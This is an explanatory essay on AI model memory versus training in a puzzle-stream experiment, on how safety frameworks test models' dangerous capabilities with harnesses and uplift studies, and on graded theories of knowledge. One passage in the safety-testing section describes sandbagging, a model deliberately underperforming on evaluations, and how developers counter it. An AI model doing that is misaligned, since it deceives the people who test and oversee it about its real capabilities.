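After the stream, the testers freeze whatever the model has kept and give the model two tests of 100 puzzles each. One has four new grids for each of the 25 types in the stream, and the other has 100 types that never appeared in it.

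A strong model might do well on both tests without having learned anything from the stream. To allow for this, Lenton and colleagues run the same model again and erase everything it has kept before each puzzle. Comparing the two runs gives the share saved:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the average percentage of the budget that the model uses on a test, and U₀ is that average for the run with everything erased. For instance, one model used 84.7% of its budget on new puzzle types before training and 60.4% after it, so the share saved is (84.7 − 60.4) / 84.7, or 0.29.

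### A teacher and a student

That model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that served as the student. The teacher was GLM-5.3 Flash, which solves over 90% of these puzzles. Both worked in a harness called prime-agent, which can run code and save notes.

To teach through notes, the teacher played the whole stream and wrote notes as it went. The student then played each puzzle with the notes as they stood at that point in the stream. In some runs, Lenton and colleagues added expert guidance, with instructions for a model to write a Python program for each puzzle type, check it against the hints, save it and look for it when the type came back.

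In the training version, the student played the stream itself. At each point in its games, the teacher wrote the reply it would have given, including its reasoning. Training then adjusted a set of extra weights to make the student more likely to reply as the teacher did.

The table gives the share the student saved, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows are simple stores that run without the harness. One keeps every hint the student has bought and shows it again for free. The other keeps a program for each type if the program reproduces the hints, and runs it automatically when that type returns.

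| What the student had | Familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% [−4, 3] | −1% [−5, 3] |
| Teacher's notes | 6% [−1, 14] | 3% [−2, 7] |
| Teacher's notes, guidance for the teacher | 1% [−5, 7] | −2% [−7, 3] |
| Teacher's notes, guidance for both | 34% [26, 42] | −5% [−10, 0] |
| Training on the teacher's replies | 57% [48, 67] | 29% [23, 35] |
| Store of hints | 37% [26, 51] | −1% [−5, 3] |
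| Store of programs | 65% [46, 86] | 3% [−2, 9] |

Only training helped the student with new types, raising the share it solved from 19% to 49%. Notes helped with familiar types only when both models had the guidance. Even then, notes did no better than the store of hints, which requires no judgement about what to keep.

Lenton and colleagues found the same problem when they ran GPT-6 Luna in three other harnesses at high reasoning effort. With ordinary settings, none saved a measurable share on either test. With the guidance, all three saved 62–72% on familiar types. The harnesses could evidently hold what the model needed, but without the guidance the model didn't store it in a form that it later found and used.

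### Notes that didn't reach the student

The student often did not see the notes, because the harness showed it only six entries at the start of each puzzle and the teacher had written many more. When only the teacher had guidance, the student opened the saved program for its puzzle type in 7 of the last 50 puzzles of the stream. When both had guidance, it opened the program in 30 of the last 50. The program gave the right output in 27 of those 30 puzzles, but the student solved only 17 of the 50 without buying a hint.

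So Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of the teacher's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into the student's prompt for every puzzle. The share saved on familiar types rose from 34% to 64% [55, 72], about as good as training. On new types it was 2% [−3, 7]. Poor delivery therefore explains why the notes did worse than training on familiar types, but not why they did worse on new ones.

They also had the teacher write the student a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unseen ones. The letter was in every prompt too, and it didn't help with new types of puzzle either.

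### How much of the difference is due to the weights

The two groups of students didn't receive the same lessons. The notes held mainly programs and hints for 25 puzzle types. Training used 21,047 of the teacher's replies, each of which showed how to reason in a situation the student had got into. Those replies total 21.3 million tokens, 162 times as much text as the student can take into account at once, so no set of notes could have delivered them all in one prompt. Training therefore has a real advantage in capacity, but that doesn't show that a given lesson works better when it is trained into the weights than when it is written in notes.

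Part of what the student learned was how to work in the harness. Before training, it failed to give a readable command in about two thirds of the test puzzles, and it solved only 18 of the 100 new types in the harness, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. Measured against the untrained student's spending in that loop, the trained student's saving on new types is about 18% instead of 29%. That is still a clear gain, and the trained student solved 47 to 52 new types each time it took the test, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

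Training on a wider variety of puzzles seems to help. When the student trained on 50 puzzle types instead of 25, it saved 40% on new types. With 100 types it saved 39%, or 46% after longer training on the same material. But changing the weights isn't enough without good lessons. When Lenton and colleagues trained the student on the results of its own games, without the teacher's replies, it stalled after a few early wins.

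The comparison covers one student, one teacher, one harness and one kind of puzzle. The intervals reflect the choice of puzzle types, but not how much the results might change in a second training run. Lenton and colleagues also tested notes and stores on harder ARC puzzles with a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On those puzzles, the store of programs saved 92% on familiar types and nothing on new ones, but nobody has trained a student on them yet.

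Lessons in the weights are also harder to correct. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can't easily edit or delete what a model has learned in training, and that new training may damage older abilities. The student showed no measurable forgetting, but each round of its training drew on all its earlier games.

### Notes that do carry over

Some notes do help with new tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash, the teacher, saved 8% [3, 12] on new puzzle types over three runs when it used notes it had written for itself.

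In *ArcMemo*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by storing general ideas instead of whole solutions. They had a model break people's solutions to 160 puzzles into reusable concepts, such as sorting objects by some property. With these notes, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 59.3% on 100 other ARC puzzles, compared with 55.2% without them. Its score without notes varied by about 3 points between runs, so some of the gain may be chance.

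Lenton and colleagues tried something close to this, without success. They told GLM-5.3 Flash to build a library of small functions that several puzzle types could share. The library had 75 functions, but 21 of the model's 25 puzzle programs simply called a complete solution stored there, and only one function was used by two programs. They then gave the model 131 ready-made functions that the familiar rules are built from. It used them in fewer than one in ten puzzles, with no measurable savings. At least for this model, the difficulty may be using general notes rather than storing them.

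Notes may also carry over better when new tasks share more with old ones. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on chores in simulated apps such as email. In some tests, the agents built up notes on one set of tasks and used them on another. Across all the agent tests, the method beat strong alternatives by 10.6% on average. A note about how an email app behaves presumably helps with any task that uses the app, while one about rotating grids helps only with puzzles that involve rotation.

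When the lessons are the same, text in the context window can work better than training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts about celebrities, such as who directed a film. After training on statements that began with the name, the model almost never picked the right name when given only the description. With the same statements in its context window, it nearly always did. The researchers largely closed the gap by having a model infer consequences of the facts and adding them to the training text. The advantage of training in *Continual-ARC* may therefore come in large part from the teacher's worked reasoning, which the notes mostly left out.

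### A saved program for the Game of 24

An earlier experiment made note-keeping look far more powerful. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models keep a page of notes and revise it with each question. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with notes. Early on, it had written a Python program that tries every combination, saved it in its notes and reused it from then on.

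The headline comparison, from 10% to 99%, exaggerates what the notes did. The version with notes also came with detailed instructions on solving problems and running code. Suzgun and colleagues tested those instructions with an empty page as well:

| Test and model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty page | Instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
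| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Completing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| AIME maths exams 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| AIME maths exams 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |

In the Game of 24, the notes account for 80 of GPT-4o's 89 extra points. On the maths exams, the instructions account for nearly all of its gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost nothing in the Game of 24 because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method.

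The file preserved working programs, which GPT-4o can't have come up with very often, since it solved only 19% of the puzzles when it started afresh each time.

Later work found that notes can get worse when a model keeps rewriting them. Suzgun and colleagues had already seen models write that earlier content was "preserved" instead of copying it out. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the simulated apps, one rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on a stream of ARC puzzles when it kept raw records of its past attempts, but 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote them into lessons.

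### Carrying over as a test of ownership

On familiar puzzle types, the student with all the teacher's files in its prompt did about as well as the trained student. The two differed only on new types. This suggests that a skill is a model's own to the extent that it carries over to new tasks. Lenton and colleagues don't make this claim, and write only about memorization and generalization.

Teachers use much the same criterion when they set exam questions that their pupils haven't seen. The criterion doesn't depend on where a skill is located, so it is consistent with the parity principle. Under that principle, files that are always at hand, like Otto's notebook, could count as the student's memory of 25 rules without giving it any skill at working out a new one.

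The criterion that knowledge must carry over to new tasks works badly for facts. Someone who knows that Tommy Morgan played the harmonica on the *Rockford Files* theme can't use this to work out who played on any other theme, and knowing your own PIN doesn't help you work out anyone else's. Yet people plainly do know such things, and the knowledge is their own.

We could require only that people can use a fact in new ways. Someone who knows about Morgan should then be able to answer the reversed question of what Morgan played on that theme. Gemini failed this kind of test after training on the celebrities. But many people who can recite the alphabet have to stop and think about which letter comes before Q, and we still say they know the alphabet. Failing to reverse a fact suggests that it is poorly connected to the rest of what someone knows, but it can still be theirs.

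Applying the criterion only to skills seems better, but an aid can meet it too. Lenton and colleagues gave the untrained student a page of general playing rules, the same one the teacher read during training. With the page in its prompt and nothing else kept, the student saved 9% [5, 14] on new puzzle types. The advice carried over, but the student would presumably lose the benefit without the page. A test on new tasks shows that whatever took the test, here the student with the page, has a general skill. To credit the model alone, the tester also has to remove the page.

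Finally, the answer depends on what counts as a new task. The stored programs work on new grids but not on new rules. Someone who has memorised a method for solving a Rubik's cube can solve any scrambled cube and may be hopeless at every other puzzle, but the skill is still their own. GPT-4o's saved program is narrow in the same way, since it works for any four numbers as long as the target is 24. A tester could change the target to 36 and see whether GPT-4o adapts the program, which would show some grasp of the method, or runs it unchanged, which would show that it has only the file.

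## Safety tests: counting what a model could do with tools added

Someone worried about misuse has little reason to care whether GPT-4o understands its Game of 24 program or only has the file. If the file held a working program for breaking into computers, the damage would be the same either way. Tests for dangerous abilities therefore count a success even when the model succeeded almost entirely because of an aid.

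They also ask a different question from a ranking. A ranking compares models under conditions that the tester chooses, whereas a test for danger asks how much someone could achieve with one particular model and any aid they could get hold of:

danger(M) = the highest value of success(M, h) for any h in H

Here M is the model, H is the set of harnesses and tools available to the people the tester is worried about, and success(M, h) is how often those people succeed using M with h, one of the harnesses or tools in H. A new harness joins H without removing the old ones, so it can raise the highest success rate but never lower it, and the danger can grow even if the model's weights stay the same.

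Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can create malware" from "inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model". The second claim can be true when the first is false, because a person can correct the model's mistakes. They wrote their account of capability for the first kind of claim, but safety rules are mostly about the second.

### What the rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

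That chapter covers models, not AI systems, but companies should still take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power it will have in use. The glossary goes further and counts versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. Harding and Sharadin would call those tools background conditions.

The *Code of Practice* requires companies to test models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include better prompts, more computing power, harnesses, tools and further training. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent harnesses and tools. The company judges expected use by the products it is planning and those it knows others have built on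 similar models.

Tests under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aim to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. Testers use the highest settings, the best harnesses available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, as an adversary could. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

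Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that using harnesses and extra computing power is a way to assess the systems people will probably build with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no specific rule about elicitation, though Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the argument that its models are risky. A model reaches the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team using it could do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

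| Document | What the thresholds or risks concern | Harness and tools in tests | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The model, including versions with different tools | Match likely misusers and expected use | No fixed date |
| OpenAI | Usually the model; in one case "a tool-augmented model" | Best available | Tools of 2021, for help to novices with known biological and chemical threats |
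| Google | "Models or systems" | Whatever suits the threat | A world without generative AI, for misuse |
| Anthropic | "AI systems" and the people using them | No specific rule | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons |

Other developers' policies vary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation and nine whose policies cover how often to test.

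OpenAI's phrase "tool-augmented model" comes from its highest threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach this threshold if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

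The distinction between model and system also affects how closely a company guards its weights. Google expects any speedup of AI research by AI to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, not from a model alone. If so, a thief who took only the weights would gain less, and Google treats this as a reason against the most expensive kinds of security. The argument is reasonable for the first few months after a theft, but a capable thief could later build a new harness.

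### Bringing out what a model can do

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester hasn't brought the ability out. METR's *Guidelines for Capability Elicitation* (2024) advises testers to check for spurious failures, such as refusals or trouble with a tool, that a little more work would fix. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, was too low because the harness kept erasing its reasoning.

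Under the Code, testers should have engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that lower the results. They should also have enough time. For most risks and methods, at least 20 working days is appropriate under the Code. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An attacker may get around a content filter, so testers first measure what the model can do without it and then test the filter separately.

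A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies that follow the Code must minimise this risk. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or, if it can't, by using a cautiously high estimate of what the model could have scored.

Even basic elicitation is easy to neglect. Anthropic (2026), on a web page about the history of its policy, reports that a 2024 review found some of its tests had left out standard techniques. These included having the model reason step by step and keeping the best answer from several runs. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

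### How much aids can add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this. They reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better data. To compare these, they converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain", or how many times as much computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as one trained with ten times the computing power and no calculator, the calculator's gain is 10.

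Most of the surveyed improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Some required changing the model's weights through further training, but this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold, and set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. If the buffer and the gains are measured on roughly the same scale, a typical improvement would have used up most of the buffer, and the best ones would have gone well past it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with more general requirements, including one to match the efforts of likely adversaries, and explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

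Gains from different aids don't simply multiply. Two aids that each give a fivefold gain might together give much less than a 25-fold gain, because they can fix the same weakness, as notes and retained reasoning partly did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

More recent measurements vary widely between tests. Changing the harness made only a small difference on Liu and Han's software repair tasks, whereas the Schema harness raised several models from low to high scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. These scores don't convert easily into computing power, but they suggest that an average gain is a poor guide for safety testers, who need to know how much the best available harness would add to a particular model on a particular dangerous task.

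### Uplift studies

A model that copies instructions from a public web page deserves no credit for them on most of the views discussed earlier. Whether it adds to the danger depends on whether its user would have found and understood the page anyway. Uplift studies try to measure this by giving the same tasks to people with and without a model:

uplift = success rate with the model and the web − success rate with the web alone

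Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so differences in skill should roughly even out. The Code lists these studies among the methods companies can use.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use the web, and the other could also use AI models.

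| | With AI models | Web only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 |

More than two thirds of the novices with AI help could grow cells in a laboratory, but so could more than half of those with the web alone. The models may have added the difference of 13.5 percentage points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Without the web-only group, the trial would have shown only the first figure, which would have made the models' contribution look much larger.

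The subtraction doesn't show where anyone's knowledge came from. Someone in the first group may have learned everything from a model, even though they could have learned it from the web. This is the problem of double causes again, but it doesn't matter here, because taking the model away from that person would not have prevented anything.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help might have lowered people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Only four or five people in each group completed the whole sequence, which is too few to rule out a real effect. The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about experts or the models of late 2026.

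### Compared with what?

The baseline of "the web alone" changes over time, because search engines now answer many queries with AI and more and more pages contain model-written text. This is a good reason to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some thresholds, or to exclude generative AI from it, as Google does.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose that a group has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack without AI, and that each of five successive models raises the chance by 2 percentage points. Each increase looks small compared with the previous model, but the fifth model's chance is 12%, up from 2% in a world without AI.

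The fixed baseline has the opposite fault. All 10 points count toward the fifth model, although the fourth would have supplied 8 of them. If anyone can already download the fourth model, withholding the fifth prevents only 2 points of the risk.

The companies' policies allow for this in different ways. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google takes into account whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

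### A model that passes this year and fails the next

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50 of 100 test tasks. With the best harness available, its new model completes 35, so the company releases it. A year later, someone publishes a harness that lets the same weights complete 55. Even if the company ran the first test well, it now has a model on the market that it would not have released had it seen this score.

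One remedy is a safety margin. If the company had added 20 points to the score before comparing it with the threshold, the model would have failed the first time. The Code requires a margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give enough warning that a model is assessed again before it reaches a critical level.

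Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. Schema's gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games were so large that almost every model would fail if the margin had to cover them. But those gains were measured from a basic harness, and a company that has already tested with the best harness only needs to allow for later improvements. A company that tests with a poor harness needs a much larger margin, so being able to use a smaller one partly makes up for the effort of good elicitation.

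The other remedy is to test again. Under the Code, a company must update its risk report if the model gets new tools, more computing power or materially different uses. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the update before the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

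Google's rule for repeating a full assessment focuses on new versions of the model. A harness that an outsider publishes is not a new version, so Google would have to notice it through monitoring after release or rely on its alert thresholds having a large enough safety margin.

Testing again helps only if the company can still act on the result. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using them with every harness released later. The margin for a downloadable model therefore needs to cover years of improvements, while the margin for a model the company can withdraw needs to last only until the next test.

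### Does every model become dangerous with enough help?

An obvious objection is that H could include almost anything. If a small, harmless model has a tool that sends every question to a much stronger model, the two together are as capable as the stronger one. If it has a human expert as an assistant, it can do whatever the expert can. By this standard, every model would fail a test for danger, and companies wouldn't learn which models need safeguards.

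The Code partly answers the objection by matching elicitation to the people in a particular scenario. If the worry is about a few amateurs with a laptop, H excludes a team of specialists but includes a published harness, however much work went into it, because the amateurs can download it.

Measuring uplift, or how much the model adds to what people could do without it, removes another part of the problem. If the expert could have carried out the attack without the small model, the model's uplift is zero. This only works if the control group has the same aids apart from the model. Comparing an expert who has the model with an amateur who has only the web would credit the model with the expert's skill.

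It also helps to test a different model in the same harness. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with the harness alone, 60% with the harness and a new model, and 58% with the harness and an old model that anyone can download. The new model adds 50 points over the harness alone, but withholding it would lower the success rate by only 2 points, because people could use the old model instead. The harness is therefore the better target for safeguards, if anyone can still restrict it.

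Sometimes a model and an aid are each useless without the other. If people succeed 60% of the time with both and never with only one, removing either lowers their success rate by 60 points. The two contributions then add up to 120 points, twice the success rate itself. That total would make no sense as a way of sharing credit, but it is fine for preventing harm, because removing either one would stop the attack.

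A tester still has to decide which future aids to include. Limiting H to what attackers have today makes the test manageable but leaves out harnesses that may appear next year. If H includes every conceivable harness, the objection applies again. The tester has to forecast what attackers will have for as long as the model remains in use, so two careful testers with the same scores could reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

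## Half-knowing: theories on which knowledge comes in degrees, applied to models

When people say that a model knows a fact, they turn results that are often mixed into a yes or no, much as a safety test does by setting a pass mark. Suppose a tester asks a model ten times who played the harmonica on the *Rockford Files* theme. It answers "Tommy Morgan" seven times and other names three times. Another model never gives the name unaided, but always does when told that the player's first name was Tommy. It seems inaccurate to say either that these models know the answer or that they don't.

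Seven correct answers out of ten is weak evidence of a model's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The rate also depends on how the software harness picks each token. If the network gives "Tommy" a probability of 70%, a harness that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print the right name about seven times in ten, while one that always picks the most probable token will print it every time. The weights are the same in both cases, so the three failures may reflect the harness more than what the model has learned.

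Other mixed results would remain whatever the harness did, and philosophers disagree about how to describe them.

### All or nothing

Most philosophers hold that you either know a fact or you don't. On this view, which Hetherington (2005) sets out and then attacks in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, a true belief is knowledge once the evidence for it is good enough. Any further evidence gives the belief better support but doesn't improve the knowledge.

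Fred Dretske held that knowing a fact, like being pregnant, doesn't come in degrees. One person can be wealthier than another, but if two people both know that a ball is red, it makes no sense to say that one knows it better. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) supports this view with evidence from language. Words for things that come in degrees usually combine with "very" or "more". We can say that someone is very tall, or regrets a decision more than a colleague does, but not that someone "very much knows" that the train is late. Stanley treats apparent exceptions, such as "she knows better than anyone that money is tight", as idioms, and it would be odd to say that she knows it better than three of her neighbours do.

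A traditionalist can accept everything the tester found about the harmonica question. The model's reliability and the probability it gives to "Tommy" both come in degrees. The only remaining question is whether they are high enough for knowledge. Nobody can say exactly how high that is, but many useful words have vague thresholds.

The evidence from grammar is weaker than it seems, because it shows how English speakers use the verb "know", and what the verb describes might come in degrees even if the grammar doesn't reflect it. We say that someone knows a city well or understands a theory better than someone else. It would be surprising if those states came in degrees and the knowledge of facts that makes them up did not.

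### Knowing how it is that something is so

Hetherington calls the opposing view gradualism, and argues for it with a very ordinary fact, that you have two hands. You also know something about how it is that you have them, for instance that they contain bones and that the fingers bend. A surgeon knows much more about this. The argument then goes:

1. If you know that something is so, you know at least a little about how it is so. At a minimum, you know the bare fact.
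2. If you know anything about how it is so, you know that it is so.
3. Knowing that it is so is therefore the same thing as knowing, to some degree, how it is so.
4. The degree can be higher or lower, so you can know the fact itself more or less well.

Someone who learns by rote from a reliable source that the Earth orbits the Sun has bare knowledge of that fact. If they then study astronomy, they come to know it better. Hetherington measures the improvement from bare knowledge, because there may be no such thing as knowing a fact completely. A fact may have infinitely many aspects, but someone who knows eleven of them still knows it better than someone who knows ten.

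The third step is the doubtful one. Someone is a parent if and only if they have at least one child, and the number of children can vary, but a mother of four isn't more of a parent than a mother of one. A traditionalist can likewise say that the surgeon knows more facts about hands but doesn't know any better that you have them. Hetherington would answer that the extra knowledge enriches the surgeon's knowledge that you have hands, because it concerns what having hands consists of. The two sides agree about what the surgeon knows, so the dispute is partly about whether to count the extra knowledge as better knowledge of the same fact or as knowledge of other facts.

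Even so, gradualism identifies a difference between models that a single question misses. One model can give only the date the Berlin Wall opened, 9 November 1989. Another can also explain that an East German official announced new travel rules too early at a press conference that evening, and that crowds then gathered at the crossings. A tester could measure this difference by counting how many follow-up questions each model gets right.

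Hetherington's later view doesn't help with a success rate of seven out of ten, because it counts even the lowest degree of knowledge as knowledge and leaves no state of half-knowing below that. Hetherington's earlier book, *Good Knowledge, Bad Knowledge* (2001), instead graded knowledge by the strength of its justification, which is closer to what a success rate measures.

### Three levels up a tree

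Recent philosophers also use "partial knowledge" in a different sense. Fiat (2025), in *Knowing to infinity*, says that you fully know something if you know it, know that you know it, know that you know that you know it, and so on without end. You partially know it if you know it but this series stops at some level. You still know the fact, but you lack some of the knowledge about your own knowledge.

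In *Omega Knowledge Matters*, Goldstein calls Fiat's full knowledge "omega knowledge" and discusses an example of someone who lacks it. A woman studied English history at school and has forgotten the lessons. If she has to guess when Queen Elizabeth I died, she reliably says 1603, but doesn't believe she knows. Goldstein thinks she knows the year without knowing that she knows it. A dog can likewise know there is food in its bowl, although it has no concept of knowledge.

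Some philosophers deny that this can happen because they accept the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains, the principle fits the view that we can tell by reflection whether our beliefs are well grounded. It fits less well with reliabilism, since a process can be reliable without our having any idea that it is.

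The main argument against the principle concerns inexact knowledge. You are looking at a tree that is 100 feet tall and looks it, but you can judge height only to within 10 feet, so you can't rule out any height between 90 and 110 feet. Do you know that the tree is taller than 65 feet?

You do, because the lowest height you can't rule out is 90 feet. To know that you know it, you would have to know it in every situation you can't rule out, including the one where the tree is really 90 feet tall. In that situation you couldn't rule out 80 feet, but 80 is still more than 65, so you pass again. Each level takes off another 10 feet:

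| Level | Lowest height still possible | Taller than 65 feet? |
|---|---|---|
| You know | 90 feet | Yes |
| You know that you know | 80 feet | Yes |
| You know that you know that you know | 70 feet | Yes |
| One level more | 60 feet | No |

At level n, the lowest height still possible is 100 − 10n feet. So you know that the tree is taller than 65 feet through level three, but not at level four. By level ten, you no longer know even a much safer claim, such as that the tree is taller than 1 foot. With a fixed margin, it seems that nobody has full knowledge of any height.

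Goldstein finds this unacceptable, because full knowledge seems to matter. It sounds wrong to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining", and it still sounds wrong with more levels of knowing added. A rule that people should assert only what they fully know would explain this. Rules of conduct also seem to require full knowledge. If you may drive home only if you are sober, then you may drive only if you know you are sober, since otherwise you are taking a risk. The same reasoning applies to that second rule, so you may drive only if you know that you know you are sober, and so on.

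Goldstein's solution is that there are at most two steps. You can know something without knowing that you know it, but if you do know that you know it, you also know that you know that you know it, and so on for every higher level. This means the margin-for-error principle can't hold in every case, so Goldstein regards it as a rule that is normally true.

Fiat argues that we needn't pay this price, and that full and partial knowledge can exist side by side while the margin-for-error principle holds. After the table this may sound impossible, but the table depends on taking off the same 10 feet every time. One of the proposals in Goldstein's book *Iterated Knowledge* (2024) is that every height has some margin greater than zero, though not always the same one. Suppose the margin is half the distance down to 80 feet:

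margin at height x = (x − 80)/2

The margin is 10 feet for a 100-foot tree, 5 for a 90-foot tree and 2.5 for an 85-foot tree. The lowest height still possible falls from 90 to 85 to 82.5, but never reaches 80. You therefore fully know that the tree is taller than 80 feet. You only partially know that it is taller than 85, because at the second level it could be exactly 85.

The arithmetic works, but it describes strange eyesight. If an 81-foot tree looked 100 feet tall, you would have misjudged it by 19 feet, yet you could rule out any height more than half a foot below the real one. Someone who wants to keep both full knowledge and margins has to explain why the margins should shrink, or find another way to stop the losses from adding up.

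### An oracle in the lecture hall

Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that the number of levels doesn't measure how well someone knows something. In one example, you count the people in a lecture hall and get 350, which happens to be exactly right. With a margin of error of 5, you know that there are at most 355. You don't know that you know it, because if there were really 355 people, you couldn't rule out 360.

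Now you ask a trustworthy oracle whether you miscounted by between 1 and 5, and it says you didn't. Your count had narrowed the number to between 345 and 355, and the oracle's answer rules out everything except 350, so you now know that there are exactly 350 people. The answer also rules out the situations in which you would have known less, so you know that you know it, and so on for a great many levels. The same is true of "at most 355", which follows from "exactly 350".

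But the oracle has given you no support for "at most 355", because it would have said the same if there had been 356 people, or 400. If you were the fire officer and 355 was the legal limit, you would have as much reason to count again as before. The number of levels has risen sharply, but your knowledge of this claim has not improved.

One could object that the oracle's answer should make you doubt your count, since it rules out so many of the numbers near 350. Salow replies by changing the questions. Suppose the oracle says that you didn't overcount and that you weren't off by between 1 and 7. On a reasonable assumption about how miscounts are distributed, this raises the chance that your original range was right from 91.9% to 94.0%, and the argument works as before for "at most 358".

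The example is a serious problem for ranking people or models by level. The levels may still matter, because it is useful for a model to indicate to users when to rely on it.

### Understanding better, and "sorta" knowing

Even traditionalists usually accept that understanding comes in degrees. Wei's *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) builds a formal logic for these degrees. The formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person i has level-n understanding of why φ is true. Level 1 is minimal understanding. Level 2 is everyday understanding, which in Wei's earlier work required an explanation and a further explanation of why the first one works. Scientists reach higher levels, and ideal understanding would require understanding at every finite level.

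A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer wouldn't be enough in a university seminar, where the standard is higher, even though the child's understanding would be the same.

Another formula, (i ≻ j)φ, means that i understands why φ is true better than j does. It compares them only on φ, so a model could understand an orbit better than a student does but understand a forest fire less well. The logic also assigns lower grades to vaguer explanations. If lightning explains a fire, then so does "lightning or arson", but the second explanation is graded lower because it doesn't specify which was the cause. This is a sensible rule for models, which can easily include the right cause by listing every possible one.

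Wei's logic takes the standards as given and doesn't specify what makes one stronger than another. It also separates understanding from knowledge, so a traditionalist can explain the surgeon's advantage by saying that the surgeon understands hands better than you do but doesn't know any better that you have them. Hetherington would welcome the idea that knowing how something is so is a kind of understanding, but would add that knowing that it is so is also a kind of understanding.

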